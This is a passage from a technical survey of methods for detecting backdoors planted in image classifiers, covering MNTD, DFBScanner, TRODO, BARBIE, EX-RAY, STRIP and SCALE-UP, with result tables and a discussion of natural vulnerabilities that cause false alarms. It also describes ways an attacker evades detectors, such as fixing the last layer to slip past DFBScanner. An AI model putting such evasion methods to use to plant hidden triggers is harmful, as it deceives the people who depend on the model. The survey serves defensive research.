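|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On MNIST, random noise does nearly as well as the optimised probes, probably because the attacker had added so many poisoned images, one for every two clean ones. When the ratio fell to 1%, the noise test's score dropped to almost 60%, while the optimised probes stayed above 95%.

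Backdoors were easier to detect here on CIFAR-10 photographs than on GTSRB traffic signs, but the tests were not equally hard. On GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, the test backdoors also linked pairs of classes that no reference backdoor had linked.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, developed a similar judge called MNTD. It also optimises the probes and the classifier together, but it trains on a much wider range of backdoors. For each backdoored reference model, a program randomly draws a mask *m*, a pattern *t*, a transparency α, a target class and a share of images to poison. It then alters those images by

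*x′* = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*((1 − α)*t* + α*x*).

A small mask with α = 0 gives a patch like the one in *BadNets*, and a mask over the whole picture gives a blended trigger. The defender needs an image set only 2% the size of the original training set, and enough computing power to train 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models.

With ten probes, MNTD reached an AUROC of 0.998 for patches and 1.000 for blended triggers on MNIST, compared with 0.920 and 0.955 on CIFAR-10. The lower scores on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect weaker reference models, whose clean accuracy was only 39%, against 61% for the models under test. On MNIST the figures were 95% and 98%. MNTD needed backdoored examples on both datasets, since a version trained only on clean models scored 0.62 for patches on MNIST and 0.64 on CIFAR-10.

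MNTD did much worse in a later comparison. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained it on 512 clean and 512 backdoored models per dataset. For patch triggers on CIFAR-10, it flagged 40.8% of the backdoored models and 58.9% of the clean ones. MNTD's two rates add up to roughly 100% in nearly all of their tests, which means it flagged about half the models in an evenly split test. The choice of threshold therefore explains some of the false alarms, but a useful detector would still have flagged more backdoored models than clean ones.

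### Traces in the weights

Some detectors examine a suspect model's weights without running the model. In the TrojAI final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe detectors that summarise each layer's weights with statistics such as the mean, the variance, the largest value and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from models labelled clean or backdoored which statistics indicate a backdoor. An attacker can reorder a network's neurons without changing what it computes, so the statistics must not depend on their order.

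When Reese and colleagues kept the dataset and trigger fixed, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. They attribute this to spare capacity, which can let a network store a backdoor as many tiny changes, each too small to stand out. They add that larger models yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples.

DFBScanner, which Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) present in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, reads only the last layer. This layer computes the score of class *k* as

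*z*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **f**(*x*) + *b*ₖ,

where **f**(*x*) holds the image's features, **w**ₖ the weights for the class and *b*ₖ a constant called the bias. For the backdoor to work, the target class must have the highest score on every triggered image. Training can achieve this by enlarging the target's weights, by aligning them with the change that the trigger makes to the features, or by raising the bias. In one CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, the target had the largest bias but its weights were not noticeably enlarged. An older detector that checks only the average weight of each class found 64.1% of backdoored models in their test and flagged 11.4% of clean ones.

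DFBScanner calculates twelve basic quantities for each class, including the mean, spread and length of its weight vector, its bias, and the angle between its weights and those of other classes. It also measures how far each quantity departs from the values for the other classes. Together with two combined measures, these make 62 indicators. The defender uses reference models to select the indicators that work best for a given dataset and architecture. Each class's score is the average of the selected indicators.

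A model with ten classes has a list of ten scores. DFBScanner compares this list with the average list for clean reference models, using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists have the same proportions. If the similarity is below a threshold, it flags the model and labels the highest-scoring class as the target. The check takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

The reference set contained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. The main test then covered ten attacks and twelve architectures.

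| Dataset | Backdoored models | Clean models | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 22 | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 600 | 126 | 90.2% | 7.1% |
| GTSRB | 2,580 | 150 | 98.4% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,120 | 84 | 98.2% | 7.1% |
| All | 4,320 | 382 | 97.2% | 4.2% |

Yu and colleagues report a lower false-positive rate, 0.95%, in their abstract. That figure comes from a smaller test, which wrongly flagged two of 210 clean models. The perfect result on MNIST is also weak evidence, because it comes from only 22 clean models.

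Two architectures account for most of the missed backdoors on CIFAR-10. The detection rate was 66% for a small six-layer network and 80% for VGG16, but at least 96% for the other four. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, it was above 96% for all six. Yu's group suggest that the two networks with low detection rates spread the anomaly over several final layers, and that having only ten classes makes this worse. Tiny ImageNet also consists of colour photographs, but it has 200 classes, and its detection rate was about as high as GTSRB's.

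An attacker who knows about DFBScanner can evade it. If the attacker keeps a clean model's last layer fixed while training the backdoor into the earlier layers, DFBScanner detects only 11.7% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 2.5% of the GTSRB models. This evasion lowers attack success by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

### Traces in the model's behaviour

MM-BD, a detector from 2024, optimises random noise to make the score of one class exceed the others by as much as possible. It repeats this for every class and flags the model if one class reaches an unusually large margin. The noise does not have to resemble the trigger, so in principle the method covers patches, blends and warps alike. However, it needs one class to stand out, and none does in an *all-to-all* attack, where the target depends on the true class, as in the next-digit version of *BadNets*.

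In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) look for a sign of a backdoor that does not depend on a single target class. Their method, TRODO, uses images unlike those the model was trained to classify, either heavily distorted versions of clean images or distorted pictures from another dataset. A classifier should have little confidence in any class for such an image. The researchers argue that a backdoor creates blind spots, where the model treats these images as if they resembled its training data, and that a small change to the pixels is enough to move an image into one.

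TRODO records the model's highest class probability for each foreign image, changes the pixels in ten small steps to raise that probability, and records it again. The model's score is the average increase. The defender uses their own clean model to set the score threshold for an alarm and the limit on the size of the pixel change. That limit is just large enough to raise the clean model's average confidence to 0.5.

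The comparison used eight attacks, with 160 backdoored and 160 clean models for each dataset. The table gives the share of models that each method classified correctly when the trigger had a single target class. PubFig is a dataset of public figures' faces.

| Dataset | TRODO | TRODO without clean images | MM-BD | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.2% | 80.9% | 85.2% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 82.7% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
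| GTSRB | 96.6% | 84.8% | 79.6% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 75.5% | 88.5% | 54.4% |
| PubFig | 88.1% | 73.2% | 65.7% | 56.7% |

Against all-to-all attacks, TRODO's average over the five datasets was 87.5%, while MM-BD's fell from 79.3% to 48.7%.

TRODO's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of foreign images. When Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues used pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, TRODO classified 94.6% of MNIST models correctly but only 78.7% of CIFAR-10 models. With photographs from the STL-10 dataset, the figures were 70.9% and 96.8%. Which dataset looks harder therefore depends on how closely the foreign images resemble the training data.

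BARBIE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, works with features inside the network and needs no images. It has six steps.

1. Cut the network at a middle layer. The second half takes a list of features and outputs a class.
2. For each class, search for features that the second half assigns to that class with high confidence.
3. Repeat the search with an added penalty for any confidence in other classes. In a backdoored model, this should bring out the features of the trigger, which the first search mixes with those of ordinary images.
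4. For each ordered pair of classes *b* and *k*, blend the features from step 3 for *b* with those from step 2 for *k*. Record the smallest share of *k* at which the output becomes *k*. If "cat" features must make up 80% of the blend to override "truck", the score is 0.8.
5. Summarise all these scores by their individual values, the averages for each class, and the spread and shape of their distribution.
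6. Compare each summary number with its range among known clean models, after widening the range by a margin. Numbers outside the range indicate a backdoor.

The target class's score can be abnormally high or low. In a trial with real images on CIFAR-10 models, its average was unusually high (0.65) when a fixed patch worked on all classes. The average was unusually low (0.17) when each image had its own trigger, because the features of one triggered image had little influence on others.

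Zhang's group tested more than 10,000 models, with 200 backdoored models for each attack and 200 clean ones for each dataset. They used 30% of the clean models to set the ranges. The detection rates below are averages over six attacks that work on images of any class and four that work on a single source class. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | False-positive rate | Detection rate, any source class | Detection rate, one source class |
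|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7-layer network | 2.3% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 3.7% | 99.1% | 92.5% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 0.3% | 99.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 98.6% | 100% |

The lowest single result was 84.0%, for a blended trigger with one source class on CIFAR-10. Each dataset had its own architecture and settings, so the table doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the images and how much from the network. Without the widening in step 6, BARBIE detected at least 94.9% of the backdoored models for every attack on the first four datasets, but also flagged 16% to 22% of the clean ones.

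### A backdoor as a single direction

Signature methods assume that a backdoor leaves a compact trace. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, March 2026) offers direct evidence for this in *vision transformers*, networks that cut an image into small squares and process a list of features for each square. An additional list, the summary token, collects information from all the squares and determines the class.

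The researchers knew the triggers, so they could run the same images with and without them. At each layer, they averaged the difference in features between the two versions. This average is a direction **r** in the space of features. To test whether the backdoor depends on it, they removed the direction from the weight matrices that write to this space:

**W**new = **W** − **r r**ᵀ**W**.

After this change, those layers can no longer add anything along **r**. In 33 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one clear failure was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100. Conversely, adding the direction to the features of clean images made the models assign 93.7% of them to the target class.

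The network processed fixed patches and diffuse triggers differently. For a fixed trigger, adding the direction to all the squares worked from the earliest layers, because the trigger always affects the same squares in the same way. However, this information reached the summary token in later layers than it did for diffuse triggers, such as the warp of *WaNet* and the image-specific noise of Li and colleagues. Karayalçin's group explain that the network can detect a slight distortion in every square separately, whereas a patch requires detectors tied to a position.

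This difference suggested a test that requires neither images nor knowledge of the trigger. For each class, it measures how strongly the weights of the first few layers contribute directly to that class's output, and it flags the model if one class scores far higher than the rest. The test easily found *WaNet* and an attack called BPP, which coarsens an image's colours, but it gave borderline results for image-specific noise and did not work for patches. Neural Cleanse has the opposite strengths, so the two could complement each other. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the training could probably evade the new test.

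### Do data-free methods avoid the need for reference models?

The main objection to learned judges is that they do well on known attacks but fail on new ones. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues argue this, and add that such judges require too many resources to train. The evidence partly supports the objection. When Kolouri and colleagues trained their probes on GTSRB models with 7 × 7 pixel triggers and tested them on 5 × 5 triggers, the AUROC was only 0.83. The probes also lost some sensitivity on unfamiliar architectures.

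The evidence on MNTD conflicts. Xu and colleagues reported that it generalised well to attacks missing from its training set, in tests that included all-to-all backdoors. But in the TRODO comparison, it classified only 23.8% of models correctly when the attacks were all-to-all. Reversing every verdict would have been right 76% of the time, so the outputs of backdoored models did differ from those of clean ones, but apparently in the opposite direction from what MNTD had learned.

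Advocates of data-free methods reply that a defender can look for a general trace of backdoors without images or attack examples. BARBIE comes close, since it needs only clean reference models. But when Yu and colleagues ran BARBIE on their own collection, it flagged 59.1% of the clean models, compared with at most 5.5% in its original main tests. The false-positive rate was 15% on MNIST, 62% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 68% on Tiny ImageNet. Yu and colleagues suspect that their clean models, trained from different random starting points, varied more than BARBIE's ranges allowed. The large gap suggests that BARBIE depends on clean reference models very similar to the suspect one, although Yu and colleagues were testing a competitor's method and may not have used ideal settings.

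DFBScanner needs no images either, but it uses backdoored reference models as well as clean ones, so it is partly a learned detector. It does not seem to need examples of every attack. When Yu's group removed half the attacks from a reference set, detection on CIFAR-10 fell only from 91.2% to 88.2%. The reference set still contained the same architectures and datasets as the suspect models, so this result doesn't show how well DFBScanner would work on an unfamiliar network.

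Using the suspect models as references for one another is a more convincing answer to the objection. Yu's group mixed three backdoored models per architecture and dataset into their clean collection and flagged the models whose scores least resembled the others'. They caught 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. Zhang's group similarly set BARBIE's ranges from collections in which 5% or 10% of the models had backdoors. The false-positive rate stayed below 7.5%, and the detection rate was at least 77% for every attack.

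Comparing a model with others suits a model-sharing site that holds many networks of the same kind, most of them clean. A customer with one unusual model can only compare that model's classes with each other, as MM-BD does. In Yu's test, even with its threshold retuned for each architecture and dataset, MM-BD found only 38.7% of the backdoored models and flagged 21.4% of the clean ones.

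## Why are clean models flagged as backdoored?

Many clean models contain *natural vulnerabilities* (sometimes called natural backdoors or natural trojans), weaknesses that come from training on ordinary data and behave like a backdoor. A small pattern that nobody planted makes the model assign most images to one class, and trigger inversion finds this pattern as readily as a planted trigger.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give an example in *EX-RAY* from a publicly available clean ImageNet model. A 25 × 25 pixel patch made the model label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch contained something like a junco's eyes and beak. A network has to use such details to tell similar birds apart, so Liu's group consider this kind of weakness inevitable.

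Clean models can also be flagged because a small pattern can turn one class into another that looks quite different. Tao, Liu and colleagues used Neural Cleanse in *Model Orthogonalization* to find the smallest such patterns in a clean ImageNet model. Turning turtles into birds took about 205 changed pixels out of 50,176, fewer than the 350 or so needed to turn dogs into cats, which look much more alike. The patterns looked meaningless to people, and Tao's group suspect that the model had overfitted to low-level details of the target class. The triggers they recovered from three backdoored ImageNet models were about as small, so no size threshold would have separated the clean model from the backdoored ones.

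### How common are natural vulnerabilities?

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models from the internet, including 20 ImageNet and 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, for natural vulnerabilities and found at least one in every model, 315 in total. One VGG16 network assigned 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class when a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels was added to them. A trigger that other researchers had planted in an ImageNet model covered five times as many pixels.

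The total of 315 is based on a generous definition, because a pattern counted if it was no larger than the trigger in a comparable published attack. One such attack replaces half the picture with part of another image, so its 99.95% success rate on the CIFAR-10 models is unsurprising. The results for small patches are more informative, with a success rate that averaged 88.31% over the 20 CIFAR-10 models and was never below 75%. Warps like those of *WaNet* averaged only 31.50%, so a working warp may be better evidence of tampering than a working patch.

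Models trained on simpler images have these weaknesses too. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that patterns recovered from clean models succeeded on 81.42% of images for MNIST, 73.66% for GTSRB and 90.48% for the faces in PubFig. But a high success rate alone does not cause a false alarm. Neural Cleanse compares the classes with one another, so a model equally weak in every class would pass.

Natural vulnerabilities seem to depend more on the training data than on the network. Tao, Wang and colleagues built patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on networks with other architectures trained on the same images. Most of the patterns still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The experiment used only CIFAR-10, so it does not show whether some datasets produce more of these vulnerabilities than others.

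*Universal Soldier* (2023) suggests that clean models might be flagged because traffic signs and larger datasets may contain class features strong enough to produce recovered patterns as small as a trigger. In a small network trained on MNIST, by contrast, a planted trigger is a stronger signal than anything in the digits. This explanation is a conjecture based on inspecting the recovered patterns, and the paper does not measure how often clean models are flagged for this reason.

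### Is it a mistake to flag such a model?

Tao, Wang and colleagues argue that a scanner should report both planted backdoors and natural vulnerabilities, because an attacker can exploit either equally well. They counted the alarms that older detectors raised on clean models as successes, and criticized the detectors for raising too few. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural vulnerabilities and ABS found 53.

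Liu, Shen and colleagues reply that nobody should blame a model's creator for a weakness that comes with the task, and that the two problems need different remedies: users should reject a model with a planted backdoor, but can use one with a natural vulnerability if they are careful. Natural vulnerabilities are also harder to remove. The training method in *Training with More Confidence* cut the success rate of planted triggers by a factor of about 55, but that of natural triggers by a factor of only 1.75.

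Whether an alarm on a clean model is an error depends on what the user wants to know. It is the wrong answer to whether anyone tampered with the model, and published false-positive rates include it for that reason, but a customer who wants to know whether the model is safe to deploy may still want to hear about it.

### The clean models that TrojAI teams misjudged

In the TrojAI competition, a server scores each team's detector on models the team has not seen. The first four rounds used image classifiers. For the programme's final report, analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best submission and listed the clean models that at least half of these submissions flagged as backdoored.

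| Round | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half the teams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | 144 | 6 | 4% |

The number for round 2 is low, even though Liu, Shen and colleagues describe it as the round in which natural vulnerabilities caused the most trouble. In their test, ABS flagged 218 of that round's 552 clean training models, but that count isn't directly comparable with the table's. A model enters the table only if many detectors fail on it, and different detectors may fail on different clean models. The table also uses each team's best submission, while Liu's group had set ABS to miss as few backdoors as possible.

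The analysts then looked for settings that the misjudged models had in common, such as their architecture or number of classes. For each setting, they compared the misjudged models with 10,000 random, equally sized groups of clean models. In round 4, only the strength of *adversarial training* stood out. This kind of training uses correctly labeled images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead the network. The misjudged models tended to have had more of it than other clean models.

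The result for round 4 alone is weak evidence because it rests on six models, and at the analysts' 95% threshold, about one irrelevant setting in twenty would appear significant by chance. The same tendency appeared in round 5, which used text classifiers, but not in every round. Many clean models with strong adversarial training were also not flagged.

The report's evidence that false alarms depend on the training dataset comes from text rounds, not image rounds. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. Rounds 6 and 9 showed a similar pattern. Reese and colleagues, who wrote the report, say these datasets may produce more natural vulnerabilities, or may differ so much from the others that detectors generalise poorly to models trained on them.

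They also propose a vulnerability score that could help to decide between these explanations. For images of one class, it compares the model's error rate *p* on *n* images that have some incidental attribute with its error rate *p′* on *n′* images that lack it:

*S* = (*p* − *p′*) / √(*p**(1 − *p**)(1/*n* + 1/*n′*)),

where *p** is the error rate on both groups together. A model's score is the highest *S* over all classes and attributes. In a trial on satellite photographs, the error rate for military facilities between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. Because *S* grows with the number of images, a high score can also reflect a small difference measured very precisely.

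A dataset's score would be the highest score among models that fit it well. Researchers could then test whether detectors raise more false alarms on datasets with higher scores. Reese's group leaves this test for future work, and no published study appears to have run it.

### Patch attacks on clean models

Reese and colleagues also tested whether clean models contain patterns like the triggers planted in TrojAI's backdoored models. They used the round 11 classifiers, which recognise synthetic traffic signs pasted onto background scenes. For each model, they started from five random seeds and optimised patches to make the model misclassify images of one class in a consistent way.

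The images measured 256 × 256 pixels. Background patches sat in the top right corner and were 48, 32 or 16 pixels wide. Patches on the sign covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of its area, and the smallest had the same form as the planted triggers.

The largest background patches had consistently high success rates, probably because the model treated them as the main sign. The smallest background patches typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models, except that only backdoored models had a group of small patches on the sign that succeeded more than 80% of the time.

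Many of these patches reproduced the planted backdoor. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of them made the model predict that trigger's target class, and most looked similar to the planted trigger. After the researchers removed the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, the difference between clean and backdoored models disappeared.

The content of the patch also mattered. Black squares and random noise had no effect when placed in the background. On the sign, a small patch of noise or a picture of an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Black patches sometimes did better, but optimised patches were always the most effective.

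Reese's group conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but did not seem to distort the competition's scores, and that they are weaker than TrojAI's planted triggers, which worked almost 100% of the time. However, the experiment could hardly have detected a distortion, because at least half the teams misjudged only one of round 11's 108 clean models. That is too few errors to check whether models with stronger natural vulnerabilities cause more false alarms. The round 11 models had also had adversarial training. Natural vulnerabilities can be much stronger without it, as in the ImageNet network with the 93.82% patch.

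### Does adversarial training reduce false alarms?

TrojAI's organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural vulnerabilities, and it seems to have helped. With the same limit on trigger size, ABS flagged a smaller share of clean models in round 3 than in round 2.

Tao, Liu and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes the size of the smallest pattern that makes a network classify 90% of one class's images as another class. In a CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training raised the average size across class pairs from 53 to 210, but clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 74.9%. In an SVHN network, the average size rose only from 55 to 78, and clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.9%.

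On ImageNet, Tao, Wang and colleagues still found small patches with success rates above 70% in models given weak adversarial training. The patches were larger than a typical planted trigger only with the strongest adversarial training, where accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary model.

The misjudged models of round 4 had more adversarial training, which is odd if such training makes natural triggers larger. Reese's group does not explain this and says the answer probably depends on each detector's design. Detectors tuned on a mixed collection of models might flag a model because its training was unusual. The most heavily adversarially trained models could then still be flagged even if natural triggers became larger on average.

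Tao, Liu and colleagues offer an alternative that lowers accuracy less. Their method picks a pair of classes, finds the smallest pattern that makes the model mistake each class for the other, trains the model to ignore both patterns, and repeats this for other pairs. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it more than doubled the average pattern size and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It also removed 81% of a scanner's false alarms. Developers can apply it to a finished model as an extra training step. On backdoored models, it cut the average success rate of planted triggers from almost 100% to 1% using 5% of the original training data.

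### EX-RAY: comparing the trigger with the difference between classes

EX-RAY examines triggers that another detector, such as ABS, has already recovered. When a trigger makes the model classify images of class V as class T, EX-RAY treats it as natural if it merely adds the features that distinguish T from V, and as planted if it works through other features.

To find the distinguishing features, the method splits the network at a late layer. Let *g*(*x*) be the features of image *x* at that layer and *h* the rest of the network. The method searches for a mask *M*, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, such that

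*h*((1 − *M*)*g*(*x*_V) + *M* *g*(*x*_T)) = T and

*h*((1 − *M*)*g*(*x*_T) + *M* *g*(*x*_V)) = V.

Exchanging the masked features between the two images must exchange their labels. The search looks for the mask with the smallest sum that does this for many pairs of images. Both labels must change because a pattern can also work by suppressing features of V, and a search in one direction would miss such patterns.

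EX-RAY computes one mask between clean images of V and T, and another between images of V with and without the recovered trigger. For each feature, it takes the smaller of the two mask values, then adds these up to get the overlap. It treats the trigger as natural if the overlap exceeds 80% of the smaller mask's sum. For example, if the mask between the classes is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) and the trigger mask is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.9), the overlap is 100% of the smaller sum, so the trigger counts as natural. If the trigger mask is instead (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 10%. A trigger also counts as natural if each mask works in place of the other. EX-RAY doesn't flag the model if all its recovered triggers are natural.

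For example, one clean model from round 2 had two classes of blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS recovered a trigger that looked like the target sign's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model. EX-RAY cleared the model because the two masks shared most of their features.

The table shows results for patch triggers, with the rates before and after adding EX-RAY.

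| Detector and models | Clean models | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, TrojAI round 2 | 552 | 39.5% → 3.4% | 92.0% → 71.7% |
| ABS, TrojAI round 3 | 504 | 41.3% → 9.1% | 93.3% → 79.4% |
| ABS, TrojAI round 4 | 504 | 70.4% → 10.5% | 95.8% → 73.4% |
| ABS, ImageNet | 17 | 41.2% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, TrojAI round 2 | 552 | 60.1% → 13.2% | 71.4% → 50.4% |

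The high rate in round 4 suggests that having too few clean images also causes false alarms. Teams received only 2 to 5 instead of 10 to 20, and a pattern that works on a handful of images is much easier to find than one that works on twenty.

EX-RAY also discards real backdoors, as the last column shows. Still, it does better than just measuring how close the triggered images' features are to those of the target class. In round 2, that simpler test left 93 false alarms and detected 188 of the 276 backdoored models, while EX-RAY left 19 and detected 198.

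EX-RAY fails when a planted trigger resembles the difference between two classes. In one backdoored model, the classes differed mainly in whether they had a red or a white border, and the trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY missed the backdoor. An attacker can also create this overlap deliberately. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to give triggered images nearly the same features as the target class. EX-RAY still detected the backdoor, but at the strongest attack setting that left the model usable, it also flagged 13 of 20 clean models. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 82% at that setting and 89% at the weakest.

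### Removing a class's own features from the search

EX-RAY examines triggers after a detector has recovered them, whereas Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, change how the detector searches for them. They argue that a class with very distinctive features can look like an outlier in a clean model and can hide the real target class in a backdoored one.

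A linear classifier scores class *k* as **w**ₖ · **y** for an image with features **y**. Suppose the weights of a clean class are a weighted sum of the features of its training images. Any **y** at right angles to all of those features then scores zero for that class. The target class's weights have an extra component from the trigger, so its score can still be positive. Restricting the search to these directions makes the target class stand out.

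Real networks are not linear, so the method uses an approximation. It learns which features identify each class from clean images, ten per class in most of the tests, and penalises the search for producing patterns with similar features. The table gives the share of clean models that three detectors flagged, before and after this change. The pair test is the search over source and target classes by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis.

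| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% → 30% | 38% → 26% | 90% → 72% |
| Pair test | 38% → 28% | 58% → 34% | 0% → 0% |
| MM-BD | 14% → 4% | 24% → 14% | 22% → 12% |

The change lowered false alarms in most cases, which supports the view that strong class features cause many of them. It did not help Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet the method still flagged most clean models.

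The table does not show that any dataset is generally more prone to false alarms than another. Neural Cleanse raised the most false alarms on Tiny ImageNet, where the pair test raised none, and the other two detectors did worst on traffic signs. Yang and colleagues also used a different network for each dataset. They tested only ten clean models per dataset, scanning each five times, so a single unusual model could shift a rate by ten percentage points.

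## How can a triggered image be spotted when it is classified?

A detector can often spot a triggered image by disturbing the classification and checking whether the model's output changes as much as it would for a normal image. The label of an ordinary cat picture depends on the ears, the fur and the outline, so obscuring them makes the model less confident. In a backdoored model, the trigger outweighs the rest of the picture, so the label may stay the same after changes that would alter the label of a normal image.

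Some detectors disturb the pixels, some disturb the network, and others leave both alone and compare the image's features with those of clean images.

### STRIP: blending in other pictures

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a test that needs only the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images. The test treats each incoming image as follows.

1. Make *N* copies of the image and blend each copy with a different clean image, drawn at random.
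2. Run the model on every blend and record the probability *y*ᵢ of each class *i*.
3. Compute the entropy of each blend's probabilities, H = −Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probabilities spread over more classes.
4. Average the *N* entropies and flag the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

Suppose a model has three classes and the test uses three blends. For a clean picture, the model's probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.9, 0.1, 0). The entropies are 1, 1.5 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.99. For a triggered picture, the probabilities are (0.99, 0.01, 0) for all three blends, so the average is 0.08. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the triggered picture and pass the clean one.

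The defender has no triggered images, so the threshold must be set using clean ones. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the scores of clean images and set the threshold at the percentile that matches the false-positive rate they will accept. In one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had a mean score of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which put the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate at 0.28.

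The table shows their results at that rate, with 100 blends per image and 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per test.

| Dataset | Trigger | Mean score of clean images | Threshold | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart, as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
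| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

According to the paper's text, misses were below 1% in every case, but this contradicts the paper's own figure for the MNIST square. Handwritten digits were therefore the hardest of the three datasets here. This may be because the formula averages the uncertainty of each blend separately and ignores whether the blends receive the same label. A clean image gets a low score, as a triggered one would, if the network confidently labels one blend "5" and the next "3". The digit network was fairly confident even about blends of clean digits, so their scores left little room to set a threshold below them.

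Blending is fast. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough to separate clean from triggered images, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond classification. The size of the trigger has little effect on detection. STRIP separated all the clean CIFAR-10 images from those with a faint Hello Kitty picture over their whole area, a kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse can fail to detect.

The test depends on the trigger still working after the image is blended with another. A source-specific trigger also needs the content of its source class, which blending weakens. When Gao's group planted a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the scores of clean and triggered images differed on average but overlapped. They treat such attacks as outside the method's scope. Warps and image-specific noise are even harder to detect, probably because blending in a second picture disrupts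 the faint pixel relationships that activate the backdoor.

### SCALE-UP: brightening the picture

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes five brighter copies of the image by multiplying all its pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and any result above 1 becomes 1, so a value of 0.1 rises to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The score is the share of copies that the classifier gives the same label as the original image, so it is 0.8 if four of the five match. The detector flags the image if the score exceeds the threshold.

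This method works with a commercial service that returns only a label, whereas STRIP needs probabilities. But five multipliers allow only six possible scores, so the user can't adjust the false-positive rate finely.

Guo and colleagues prove that a triggered image must keep its label when brightened, but only for a simplified model and as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers usually poison far fewer images, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

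Clean images of some classes also keep their labels when brightened, which causes false alarms. A second version of SCALE-UP corrects for this by using the mean and standard deviation of the scores for clean images of the predicted class. With 100 clean images per class, the correction raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet. The table compares the corrected version with STRIP.

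| Trigger | CIFAR-10: STRIP | CIFAR-10: SCALE-UP | Tiny ImageNet: STRIP | Tiny ImageNet: SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (*BadNets*) | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.947 |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 0.475 | 0.925 | 0.501 | 0.946 |
| Image-specific noise | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.949 |
| Average of six attacks | 0.758 | 0.933 | 0.745 | 0.909 |

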